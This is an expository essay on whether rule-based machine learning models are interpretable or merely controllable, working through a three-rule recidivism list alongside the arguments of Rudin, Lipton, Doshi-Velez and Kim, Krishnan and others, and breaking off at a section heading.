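# Are Rule-Based Models Interpretable, or Only Controllable?

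## Rule-based models and the two properties claimed for them

A rule-based model makes decisions using explicit if-then rules. It checks the features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income, a patient's medical history or a defendant's age, against the rules' conditions and returns the outcome of a rule whose conditions hold. Such models suit tables of data in which every column means something by itself, such as credit files, medical records and criminal records. Machine learning researchers usually present them as the standard example of an "interpretable" model, meaning one that people can understand. Critics answer that nobody has defined "interpretable" well enough to justify using it. Some add that the real benefit of rules is control, because a person who objects to a decision can find the rule behind it and change it.

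### Lists, sets and trees

In a decision list, the rules stand in a fixed order, and the first rule whose condition holds decides the case. A default at the end decides every case that meets none of the conditions. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) states that, for conditions p₁, p₂ and so on, rule k decides a case only when pₖ is true of it and p₁ to pₖ₋₁ are all false. The second requirement is easy to forget when reading down a list. The fifth rule, for example, applies only if the first four conditions are false, so its text does not give the full condition under which it applies.

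The rules in a decision set have no order, and several may apply to the same case. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for a version in which every rule leads to the same positive outcome, so the answer is yes if any rule applies and no otherwise. Rules that apply to the same case therefore cannot conflict. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) allows rules with different outcomes, so one rule may grant a loan to an applicant whom another refuses, a conflict the paper calls rule overlap. If the set has no default, there may also be cases to which no rule applies. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no learning method that guarantees a set free of both defects, so they left decision sets out of the rest of their study.

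In a decision tree, each answer to a question leads down a branch to the next question, and the leaf at the end of the branch holds the outcome. Rudin and colleagues point out that decision trees, lists and sets convert into one another, since a decision list is a one-sided tree, writing out each path to a leaf as a rule turns a tree into a list, and the leaves of a tree or list make up a decision set. Conversion preserves the decisions but not necessarily the size. According to *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019), which builds here on work by Rivest from 1987, lists with a given maximum number of conditions per rule can express strictly more than trees of the same depth. A procedure that requires a large tree may therefore fit on a few lines as a list.

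### Rules from experts and rules from data

In an expert system, people who know a field supply the rules. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) dates hand-made logical models of this kind to the 1970s, the decade of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Alternatively, an algorithm can find the rules in past cases with recorded outcomes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces rule-based machine learning to the 1960s, and Rudin and colleagues credit Morgan and Sonquist with the first decision tree algorithm, in 1963. Unlike an expert's rule, which records a belief about how the field works, a learned rule records a regularity in one body of data that possibly nobody believed in beforehand.

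Many learning algorithms are greedy: they add whichever condition helps most at that moment and never go back to repair a bad choice. Such methods, Rudin complains, might use 200 conditions where 5 would have been as accurate. Angelino and colleagues built an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) to avoid this. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

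λ is the penalty for each rule in a list. Angelino and colleagues set it at 0.005 for most of their lists predicting repeat offending, so an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in the training set.

The researchers first form candidate conditions by joining at most two features, which gave about 122 candidates for these data. CORELS then tries the candidates in different orders and gives each rule whichever outcome is more common among the people it applies to. There are about 1.8 million possible lists of three rules and about 25 billion of five, so trying them all is impractical. For each unfinished list, CORELS computes the best score that any completion of it could reach. If it has already found a list that scores at least that well, it drops the unfinished list and every list that begins with it. When no lists remain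 to examine, the researchers have a list and a proof that no other list from those candidates scores better.

### A list of three rules

Rudin prints one product of CORELS in full. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Else, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Else, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
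4. Else, predict no arrest.

The data come from Broward County, Florida, and cover people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It needs more than 130 factors, but the short list is about as accurate on these data. In the list, "arrest" means a new criminal charge within two years of the assessment, which is how Angelino and colleagues identified repeat offenders.

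Rule 1 applies to males aged 18 to 20. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record meets both conditions, so the outcome is "arrest" and the procedure stops without checking Rules 2 and 3 or his criminal record.

For a man of 30 with three prior offences, Rules 1 and 2 both fail on age, although he meets Rule 2's condition on priors. Rule 3 fails because it requires more than three priors, so the default gives "no arrest", but one more prior offence would have reversed the result.

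Since all three rules predict arrest, their order doesn't affect anyone's prediction. A 19-year-old man with five priors satisfies both rule 1 and rule 3, and rule 1 applies only because it comes first. Angelino and colleagues note that lists like this can be rewritten without an order, as "predict arrest if any of the three conditions holds, and otherwise predict no arrest." Order would matter if someone added a rule with the opposite outcome. Placing "if the person is over 40, predict no arrest" above rule 3 would change the prediction from arrest to no arrest for everyone over 40 with a long record, while placing it below rule 3 would change no predictions.

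Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times on overlapping parts of the data. Seven runs gave lists much like the printed one, but with an age band of 21 to 22 in the second rule. The other three gave lists with a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. The exact ages therefore depend partly on the sample and on how the researchers grouped ages before the search. Rudin's comparison with COMPAS also marks sex as an optional factor.

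### Interpretability, transparency and explanation after the fact

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its decisions, though its exact meaning is in dispute. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand, and these constraints differ from field to field.

A decision process is transparent if people can inspect and follow its actual steps. A process can fail either condition. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that are merely secret, and she puts COMPAS among the secret ones. Experts designed it without any standard learning algorithm, and she infers from its documentation that it would be an interpretable model if it were not proprietary. The machine-learned rules in this case are short and public, unlike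 the procedure that the experts wrote.

A narrower notion is simulatability, a person's ability to work through the whole model by hand and get its output in reasonable time, as with the two men above. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) treats it as the most demanding of three levels of transparency. The next level, decomposability, requires only that a person can make sense of each input, parameter and calculation. The lowest is algorithmic transparency, where a person can understand through mathematical analysis how the model gets from input to output. A rule-based model can drop to a lower level as it grows, because nobody can keep all the rules in mind when there are too many, though each rule may stay readable.

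A post hoc (after-the-fact) explanation describes a model's decisions from outside the model, often using a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The simpler model may match most of the original's outputs and still misdescribe how the original produces them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a simpler model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which the original never used.

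### Three kinds of control

Controllability is the degree to which a person can change a system's decisions as intended without changing others. Engineers use the word more broadly. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly issued a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers observation of a system's state, transitions between states, and the process and cost of transferring control. The AI Standards Hub, a catalogue of such documents, describes a spectrum from no external control to direct control and treats intervention as a transfer of control between the system and a human or other outside agent.

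When a model makes decisions about people, it helps to distinguish control over the model itself, over a single decision, and over the limits within which the model may work.

*Editing the model* changes the procedure for every later case. Suppose officials think rule 1 is too harsh and replace "18 to 20" with "18 to 19". The prediction for men of 20 with three or fewer priors changes from "arrest" to "no arrest". Men of 20 with more priors are still predicted "arrest", because rule 3 applies to them, and nobody else's prediction changes. Anyone with the list can work this out by hand before making the edit.

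*Overriding a single decision* means that a judge sets the prediction aside for one defendant, typically because of a fact that the model does not use. The model stays the same, so the next defendant with the same features gets the same prediction. COMPAS, for instance, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Rudin reports that judges are instructed to combine that with the COMPAS score themselves, though she suspects that many do not know of the omission.

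*Setting limits in advance* means imposing them before the model learns or before anyone uses it. Angelino and colleagues left race out of the candidate features in most of their analysis, after a run that included it produced no rule mentioning it. A designer can also require that the estimated risk fall with each step down the list, so that the people at highest risk come first. Such limits can take work to impose. Angelino and colleagues say that adding further fairness constraints to CORELS would require revising both the code and the mathematical bounds that guide its search. Other limits apply to how a model is used. For example, a court could forbid detention based on a prediction alone, whatever model made it.

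### Two questions

Researchers disagree about whether rule-based models are interpretable. Rudin argues that they are if the model is small enough and its features mean something to the people who use it, because the rules are the computation itself and need no second model to explain them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that reading the rules is not enough, since the conditions a person reads off a list or a tree may include some that the decision did not need. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that interpretability depends on the size of the model and on who is reading it. A more sceptical position is that the question cannot be answered until "interpretable" is defined, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think a rigorous and widely accepted definition is unlikely. Another position is that rules are only controllable, and that people have mistaken the ease of changing them for an understanding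 of them.

That reply depends on whether control over a decision process is evidence that the process is transparent or a separate property. Some accounts treat the two as one. D. Gunning, quoted by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, describes the aim of explainable AI as enabling people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as if these were parts of one achievement. Others treat them as separable. Rudin and colleagues remark that interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify or modify a decision afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of a heart on a scan. Control can hardly substitute for interpretability in such cases if the two are the same thing. An intermediate answer is that it depends on the kind of control, because a person must know something about the steps to foresee exactly what an edit will do, but can overrule a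 result without knowing anything about them.

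## Why interpretability has no agreed definition

Machine learning researchers have no standard definition of interpretability, so looking the word up can't settle whether rule-based models are interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a meaning that nobody had written down or the term was ill-defined, and his reading of the literature suggested the latter. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept "ill-defined".

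Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a gap between what a learning algorithm optimises, usually accuracy, and what people want from the model in use. An algorithm used in hiring should be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but lawfulness is hard to express as a number to maximise, so people ask to see how the model works instead. They may want reasons to trust it, clues about causes, a sign that it will work in a new setting, or evidence that it is fair. A property that helps with one of these aims may not help with the others.

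### Several properties under one name

The three levels of transparency that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe appear in Lipton's paper as three separate properties.

Lipton points out that simulatability, being able to work through the model by hand, could depend either on the size of the model or on the work that one case requires, and a decision tree can be large even though each case requires little work. A balanced tree of yes-no questions with 512 leaves is too large to keep in mind, yet each case passes through only nine questions. By contrast, in a decision list of 500 rules, a case that meets none of the conditions reaches the default only after 500 checks.

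Lipton concludes from this that no type of model is inherently interpretable. He writes that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than "comparatively compact neural networks". A neural network passes numbers through layers of weighted sums, and a very small one, with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, has only 13 adjustable numbers. A person with a calculator could work through it faster than through 500 rules. Lipton offers no measurements, and his remark concerns only the amount of calculation, so the person doing the sums might still not know what the 13 numbers mean. His remark does show that if-then form isn't enough by itself to make a model interpretable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out the decision mentally. This doesn't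 contradict Rudin's claim, because she calls rule-based models interpretable only if they are small.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each part of it makes sense, such as a tree node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features do not qualify. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable, but under Lipton's wording a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. Anyone could work through three rules about "feature 7" and "feature 12" by hand without knowing what any of them meant.

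Even careful writers use "algorithmic transparency" in two senses. Lipton applies it to the learning algorithm, which is transparent if, for example, someone can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. CORELS does well by this standard because it proves that no other rule list from its candidates scores better. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues apply the term to how the finished model gets from input to output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* does the same, and gives the example of a model that finds the most similar past case and assigns its outcome to the new case.

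Lipton also counts post hoc explanation as a notion of interpretability that competes with transparency. It is the only notion that humans satisfy, since people can give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the decision. He warns that such explanations can be plausible but false, as when admissions officers cite "leadership" to hide discrimination.

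His advice is to fix one definition and show that the model meets it, but researchers must still choose how to measure that. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that there is no specific protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas earlier researchers had measured how far people's estimates were from the output. The two methods agree for a rule list that predicts only "arrest" or "no arrest", but researchers must also decide how long people may take and how many mistakes they may make.

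### Testing the claim on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it to people "in understandable terms". They admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", so their definition depends on what counts as "understandable". In their account, researchers either show that a system is useful and infer that it must be interpretable, or declare a class of models, such as rule lists, interpretable and look for the best model in that class. Both approaches rely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim want evidence instead, and they describe three levels of it.

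*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations with real people doing real tasks. For the arrest list, researchers would have judges or pretrial officers handle cases with the list, then measure whether they caught more wrong predictions or discriminated less. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the results compared with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. A good result would be strong evidence, but only about that task.

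*Human-grounded evaluation* uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output for a new case. They might also say what would have to change for the output to be different, which is hard even with three rules. The list predicts arrest for a man of 21 with four prior offences, because he has more than three. He would need three fewer offences to change the prediction, because with two or three he falls under the rule for people aged 21 to 23, which also predicts arrest. A participant who looks only at the rule for more than three offences will answer that one fewer is enough. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) found few studies with people, but one had compared decision sets with decision lists.

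*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses no human subjects. Researchers choose a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules, and show that their model does well on it. CORELS works this way, since its score penalizes each rule by λ. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Without those experiments, the result shows that the list is short but not whether its shortness helped anyone.

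### Understanding for whom, and for what

Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the results to vary with the reader. A doctor at a bedside has little time to study a model, while a scientist may have days. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one, so the penalty on rules could make a list worse for them. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a programme on the safety of autonomous systems, Ward says that developers generally need to understand the whole model, while end-users need explanations of individual decisions. For the arrest list, a developer would need to understand every rule, while a defendant might need only the one that applied to him.

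Differences in purpose can even reverse the meanings of "explanation" and "interpretation". In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American standards institute NIST, Broniatowski (2021) uses "explanation" for an account of the mechanism and "interpretation" for what an output means to a user with particular goals. When a car's warning light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

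Rudin would call a short list of rules interpretable, but Broniatowski would call it explainable. He reprints a learned list of seven rows that predicts whether customers will leave a service provider. Customers with a one-year contract who stream films get a probability of 0.20, and others with that contract get 0.054. He describes such rules as "verbatim", a psychologist's term for a detailed, literal representation, as opposed to the gist on which people prefer to base decisions. The rows give the exact mechanism, but not the reason streaming matters or what the company should do about it. In Broniatowski's terms, the list becomes interpretable only for someone who knows enough about the business to supply the meaning.

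*Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical literature, argues that people care about different aspects of interpretability, but that it is an objective fact whether a model has achieved a particular one. For example, whether court staff can work out any defendant's prediction from a given list of rules within a minute does not depend on who asks. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) proposes sorting kinds of interpretability by which part of a machine learning system people want to explain and which part they use to explain it.

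### Whether anyone needs the concept

Maya Krishnan doubts that better definitions are the right goal. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretable" and related terms lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms. Defining the word as "understandable" doesn't help, because it's still unclear what must be understood. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three candidates: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, and the reasons that would justify it. Without an adequate account of the concept, Krishnan says, nobody can judge whether a technical feature captures it. For rule-based models, this would mean nobody can say whether interpretability consists in having few rules or just often accompanies it.

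Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. A person who answers "why did you say that?" by describing how their neurons fired has given a cause but not a justification. She thinks the distinction is clearest for neural networks, but it also applies to rules. If the list outputs "arrest" because a defendant is 19 and male, he could follow every step and still ask what justifies treating him that way.

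She argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and should pursue that goal directly. An auditor can check whether the arrest list treats racial groups differently by comparing its error rates for each group, without reading any rules. Reading them could even mislead the auditor, because the list never mentions race but uses criminal history, which correlates with race in data of this kind. Grote makes a related argument about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity matters there insofar as it may keep a model from working on new patients or hinder clinicians who use it to make decisions.

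Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick" and give two replies. The first is that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is a goal of science. They weaken this reply by observing that people seek to understand phenomena worth studying, and a court's risk tool may not be one. The second, better reply is that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money, which people can want before deciding what to buy.

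Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incomplete problems strengthens this reply. An auditor can test directly only for faults that somebody has thought of, and in complex tasks nobody can list every fault. Lipton mentions a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed care, those patients would have received less. A designer would be unlikely to think of testing for that, but a doctor who saw "asthma lowers risk" would question it at once.

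The comparison with money is limited, because the same money can buy different things, while a person who can calculate a model's output may still be unable to justify it. Krishnan's objection is therefore stronger against the undivided concept of interpretability than against the separate properties Lipton names. She doesn't claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", as Pedeferri quotes her.

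### A formula in place of the word

Margot and Luta (2021), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, accept that no exact definition exists and propose a number:

interpretability = α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. Margot and Luta set each to one third. The three terms, each normally between 0 and 1, are:

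- predictivity = 1 − (the model's error ÷ the error of a crude baseline, such as always predicting the commonest outcome)
- stability = 2 × (rules that appear in both of two rule sets) ÷ (total number of rules in the two sets), where the algorithm learns each set from a separate sample
- simplicity = (number of conditions in the smallest model under comparison) ÷ (number of conditions in this model)

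The stability comparison first sorts numerical values into bands, so that a trivial difference in a threshold doesn't make two rules count as different. The printed CORELS list and its variant with an age band of 21 to 22 share two of their three rules, which gives a stability score of 2 × 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, unless the banding makes the remaining pair identical too. The printed list has five conditions, counting an age band as one, while a list of 500 rules with two conditions each has 1,000. If only these two models were compared, their simplicity scores would be 1 and 0.005.

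Only the simplicity term bears on whether a person can follow the model, and it measures how much there is to read. It does not measure whether the features mean anything to the reader or whether the reader would predict the output correctly. Margot and Luta concede that 100 rules of one condition score the same as one rule of 100 conditions, which they call debatable. The term also leaves out the extra work of tracking the order of rules in a decision list.

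Predictivity doesn't measure understanding, since an accurate model can be opaque. Stability describes the algorithm more than any one model, though it does help a reader judge how far to trust a rule as a finding about the world. Together these two terms can outweigh simplicity in an interpretability score. On a dataset called Machine, the Node Harvest algorithm's model had roughly twenty times as many conditions as the Covering Algorithm's, and their simplicity scores were 0.04 and 0.90. Node Harvest still scored slightly higher for interpretability, at 0.56 against 0.55.

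The rankings also change with the data. Margot and Luta call the rule learner RIPPER the most interpretable of three classification algorithms, but the decision-tree method CART has a higher average score on two of their three datasets. They say that a high score makes an algorithm interpretable in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, but they didn't test the score on people, so it remains an unvalidated proxy. The score is also meaningless for a single algorithm on its own. They suggest surveying people about how large a rule set they will accept, which would give simplicity a fixed threshold.

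### A reason for each decision from a secret model

Many writers treat "interpretable" and "transparent" as synonyms. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, distinguish them for a practical reason. American law entitles rejected loan applicants to a specific explanation, but lenders want to keep their models secret. A competitor could copy a lender's model by submitting many invented applications and training on the decisions and explanations.

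The paper on Faithful Defense calls a model interpretable if it comes with a faithful reason for each decision that needs one, and transparent if outsiders can see or reconstruct the whole model. It covers decision sets in which every rule leads to the same outcome, here a refusal. An explanation is faithful if it contains all the conditions of some rule that the applicant meets, even if it adds other conditions that are also true of the applicant. For example, if the rule is "income below 5,000", a lender may tell a 20-year-old applicant that the reason was "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". This explanation is faithful by the definition, but it hides that the lender refuses everyone with that income. The Faithful Defense method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation, within a set length, covers as few people in the data as possible.

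Zhong and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the lender could have split the rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for people over 20. The decisions would be the same, and the lender could then quote the first rule word for word. But the applicant may well conclude, wrongly, that turning 21 would help. The notice Zhong and colleagues propose, that there may be other reasons for the refusal, doesn't correct that mistake. An abductive explanation, which keeps only the facts needed to guarantee the decision, would leave age out.

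The separation also changes whether secret models can count as interpretable. Rudin had earlier inferred that COMPAS would be interpretable if it were not proprietary. Under the definition in the paper she co-wrote, a model can be interpretable while still proprietary, provided its owner gives faithful reasons. But Lipton's strictest sense of transparency requires a person to take in the entire model, so separate reasons would not be enough, however many the owner gave.

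### The definitions applied to two lists

The table compares the three-rule CORELS list with a hypothetical list of 500 rules. In this example, the long list is public, a greedy algorithm produced it, and each rule predicts arrest from two conditions on features as simple as age and prior offences. If some rules predicted "no arrest", a faithful reason for a prediction might have to add that many earlier rules did not apply, which could make it very long. Where a definition requires an experiment, the entry gives only the expected result.

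| Definition | CORELS list, 3 rules | List of 500 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Yes | No; one case can take 500 checks |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Yes | Yes; each rule is as readable as in the short list |
| Algorithmic transparency of the learning method (Lipton) | Yes; CORELS proves its list optimal | Doubtful; the greedy steps are clear but carry no such proof |
| Post hoc explanation (Lipton) | Possible, but hardly needed | Possible; a summary could mislead |
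| Application-grounded test (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Open until judges or officers try it | Open until judges or officers try it |
| Human-grounded test (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Probably passes on predicting outputs; less certain on what would change them | Probably fails under a time limit |
| Functionally-grounded test, by number of rules (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Passes, if experiments support the measure | Fails, on the same condition |
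| Meaning for the user's purpose (Broniatowski) | Only if the user can supply it | Only if the user can supply it, and harder to extract |
| Direct test of the underlying aim (Krishnan) | No verdict on interpretability; test for fairness or justification | The same |
| Score for rule models (Margot and Luta) | Simplicity 1; total depends on accuracy and stability | Simplicity 0.005; total could still be higher |
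| Faithful reason for each decision (Zhong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes; the rule that applied is enough |
| Whole model open to outsiders (Zhong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, because it is public |

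## The case for calling rule-based models interpretable

Rudin has made the fullest case for calling short rule-based models interpretable. She offers no general definition of the word because she thinks none can ever suit every field. For tables of data with meaningful columns, she often recommends sparsity, which for a rule list means few rules with few conditions. She bases this on the psychological finding that people can handle at most about seven things at once, give or take two. The arrest list from Broward County has five conditions, so by that standard a reader can take in all of it.

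That standard is a claim about readers, and only experiments can support it. But most of Rudin's case rests on other grounds and would still hold if seven were the wrong number.

### A model that is its own explanation

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation, in which a second model imitates the first, must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original completely, people could use it instead. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant cannot know which group he is in. A short rule list needs no second model. People read the procedure that produces the decision, so the explanation cannot differ from the model.

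An imitation can also rely on features that the original never used, and Rudin thinks this misled critics of COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS in which race had an effect alongside age and criminal history, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If a linear model fits the effect of age badly, part of that effect can appear as an effect of race, so COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders can't inspect COMPAS to find out, whereas they can read the three-rule list and see that it doesn't use race.

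Rudin's argument does not fully support her phrase "Explanations must be wrong". The phrase holds for a second model meant to stand in for the first everywhere. But a statement about a single decision, such as "the lender refused this applicant and would have done so at any age", can be true without reproducing the model. Rudin's later work with Zhong on faithful reasons for loan refusals depends on such statements being possible. The remaining advantage of rule lists is that a reader can check the statement against the rules, whereas the customer of a secret or unreadable model has to trust whoever made it.

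A rule list also explains only how the model works, which Rudin distinguishes from how the world works. Angelino and colleagues warn that lists from CORELS are not causal models and that nobody should base policy on them. For example, the second rule of the arrest list stops applying to a man with two prior offences when he turns 24, but that doesn't mean turning 24 makes him any less likely to reoffend.

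Short procedures leave less room for clerical errors. If people mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, the chance that a COMPAS survey with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. (Rudin says only that it is more than one in two.) For the arrest list, which needs three facts, the chance is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Many errors would not change the result, but Rudin reports that some have determined bail decisions. A defendant can also check three facts against his own record in a minute.

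Rudin allows the whole model to be large in some cases, since a rejected loan applicant needs to see only one rule that applied to her, even if the lender uses hundreds. Falling rule lists, in which the estimated risk drops with each step, work similarly in medicine. They identify the patients at highest risk of death with a few conditions and use the longer chains of conditions for the low-risk groups.

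### How the short list compares with COMPAS

A court would have little use for a readable model that predicted much worse than an unreadable one, so Angelino and colleagues compared their lists with COMPAS on the Broward County data. They split the data into ten parts and tested a list on each part after learning it from the other nine. On average, the lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points across the ten tests. Each test covered roughly 690 people, so the gap comes to three or four people per test, far too few to show that either is better. According to Rudin, the two also have similar rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders.

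The comparison with COMPAS may favor CORELS, which was trained and tested on data from Broward County, whereas experts built COMPAS from surveys and their own knowledge. The result also doesn't show how accurate CORELS's rule lists would be in another county. COMPAS is a poor example of complex machine learning too, since Rudin herself thinks it would be readable if it were public. Random forests are a better comparison because they combine the votes of many decision trees and can learn from the same data as CORELS. Angelino and colleagues report that their lists were as accurate as random forests. In Broward County, then, neither the secret model nor the more complex one was more accurate than the lists, though all three methods were wrong about roughly one person in three.

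Rudin thinks that on structured data with meaningful features, properly prepared, neural networks and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or decision lists. One of her examples is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team won a prize for instead submitting an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature and needs no further explanation. Rudin says the interpretable models in that competition performed as well as the others. She suspects that such results are underreported because reviewers reject papers with small gains, which encourages authors to tune their rivals' methods badly. She doesn't extend the claim to photographs or sound, where deep learning clearly performs better.

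She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin recalls that the black box she tried first recommended repairs that made no sense. She switched to very simple models that the power company's engineers could read, and the engineers found faults in both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose above that of any of the black boxes.

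This is one participant's account of one project, and no second team kept using the black box for comparison. The mechanism is still plausible, because the engineers could question a strange result about cables just as a doctor would question "asthma lowers risk".

### Many models that fit equally well

If accurate short models turn up this often, there ought to be a reason. Rudin finds it in what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a given dataset, many quite different models may predict about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of them:

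Rashomon set = every model in the chosen class whose error ≤ (error of the best known model) + ε

Here ε is the loss of accuracy that people are willing to accept, say one percentage point.

The argument starts from noise in the data. Suppose 100 people in the data share the same age, sex and number of priors, and 60 of them are back in court within two years. Any model that uses only those features, however complicated, must give all 100 the same prediction, so it can be right about at most 60. Adding features would split the 100 into smaller groups, but the differences between small groups are partly luck, and a model that fits them will do no better on new people. Many models therefore perform too similarly on the data to tell which is best. Rudin reasons that such a large and varied set of models probably includes some that a simple model can approximate closely, and if so, the simple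 model belongs to the set too.

In 2018 she proposed this as a hypothesis. In the AIhub interview she says that she and her collaborators now have several proofs that simple models perform as well as complex ones under "very general conditions when there is noise in the data". In her abstract for a seminar at the University of Washington, she concludes that the main reason for using black boxes in decisions that deeply affect people has gone. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, summed up her keynote that spring similarly, writing that people are free to choose a simple model when many models predict equally well.

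The argument suggests that a simple and accurate model exists, but finding one can be very hard. Simplicity here also refers to mathematical form, such as the number of terms or leaves, and no theorem shows that a particular reader will understand a model that is simple in this sense.

A person also can't learn from a rule list why it was chosen over another. A man of 23 with two prior offences falls under the second rule of the printed arrest list, which predicts "arrest". In seven of the ten runs of CORELS, the second rule covered only people aged 21 and 22, and the prediction for him would be "no arrest". Each list was the best available for the nine tenths of the data it was fitted to. The man can see exactly why either list gives its result, but not why the court uses the one that counts against him.

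Critics of decision trees consider this a defect, which they call instability. Rudin considers it an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, or add a fairness requirement, without losing accuracy. She acknowledges that others in her field disagree. She also warns against reading too much into a single model, since a feature that matters in one good model may be irrelevant in another. She recommends examining the whole set to find out which features all the good models need.

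In 2026 she still accepts black boxes for work that a person will check afterwards, and for advertising and labelling pictures of dogs, where mistakes do little harm. She says nobody knows how to make large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Her claim for rules is limited to the problems they suit, mostly high-stakes decisions made from tables of noisy data.

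### Why trees and linear models are easy to follow

Philosophers have mostly asked why neural networks are hard to interpret. In *ML Interpretability* (2022), Räz instead asks why linear models and decision trees are so easy to interpret. He finds that different kinds of model are interpretable in different ways, but that we can say clearly what the interpretability of each kind consists in.

Rudin gives an example of a linear model, a scoring system that uses five items to estimate a person's risk of being arrested within three years of release. Having two or more prior arrests adds a point, as does being 18 to 24 at release, while being 40 or older subtracts one. Total scores range from −1, for a risk of 11.9%, to 4, for a risk of 95.3%. Someone with one point for arrests, one for age and nothing else scores 2, for a risk of 73.1%. Each item adds or subtracts the same number of points regardless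 of the others, so a reader can see that being 18 to 24 always adds one point to the score.

No such answer exists for the arrest list, because having two priors instead of none changes the prediction for a woman of 22 but not for a woman of 30. However, the list shows directly how the features combine, which a sum of points does only if its designer adds an item for the combination.

These are separate things to understand about a model, and making the model larger affects them differently. A scoring system with 60 items is tedious to add up, but each item can still be understood on its own. In a list of 60 rules, nobody can understand the last rule without the 59 before it. Räz also looks at more flexible relatives of the linear model that keep part of its interpretability. Generalised additive models, for example, replace each fixed weight with a curve but still add up the contributions.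 If-then form is therefore only one source of interpretability, and it isn't the best one for showing how much a feature counts.

### How rarely researchers ask readers

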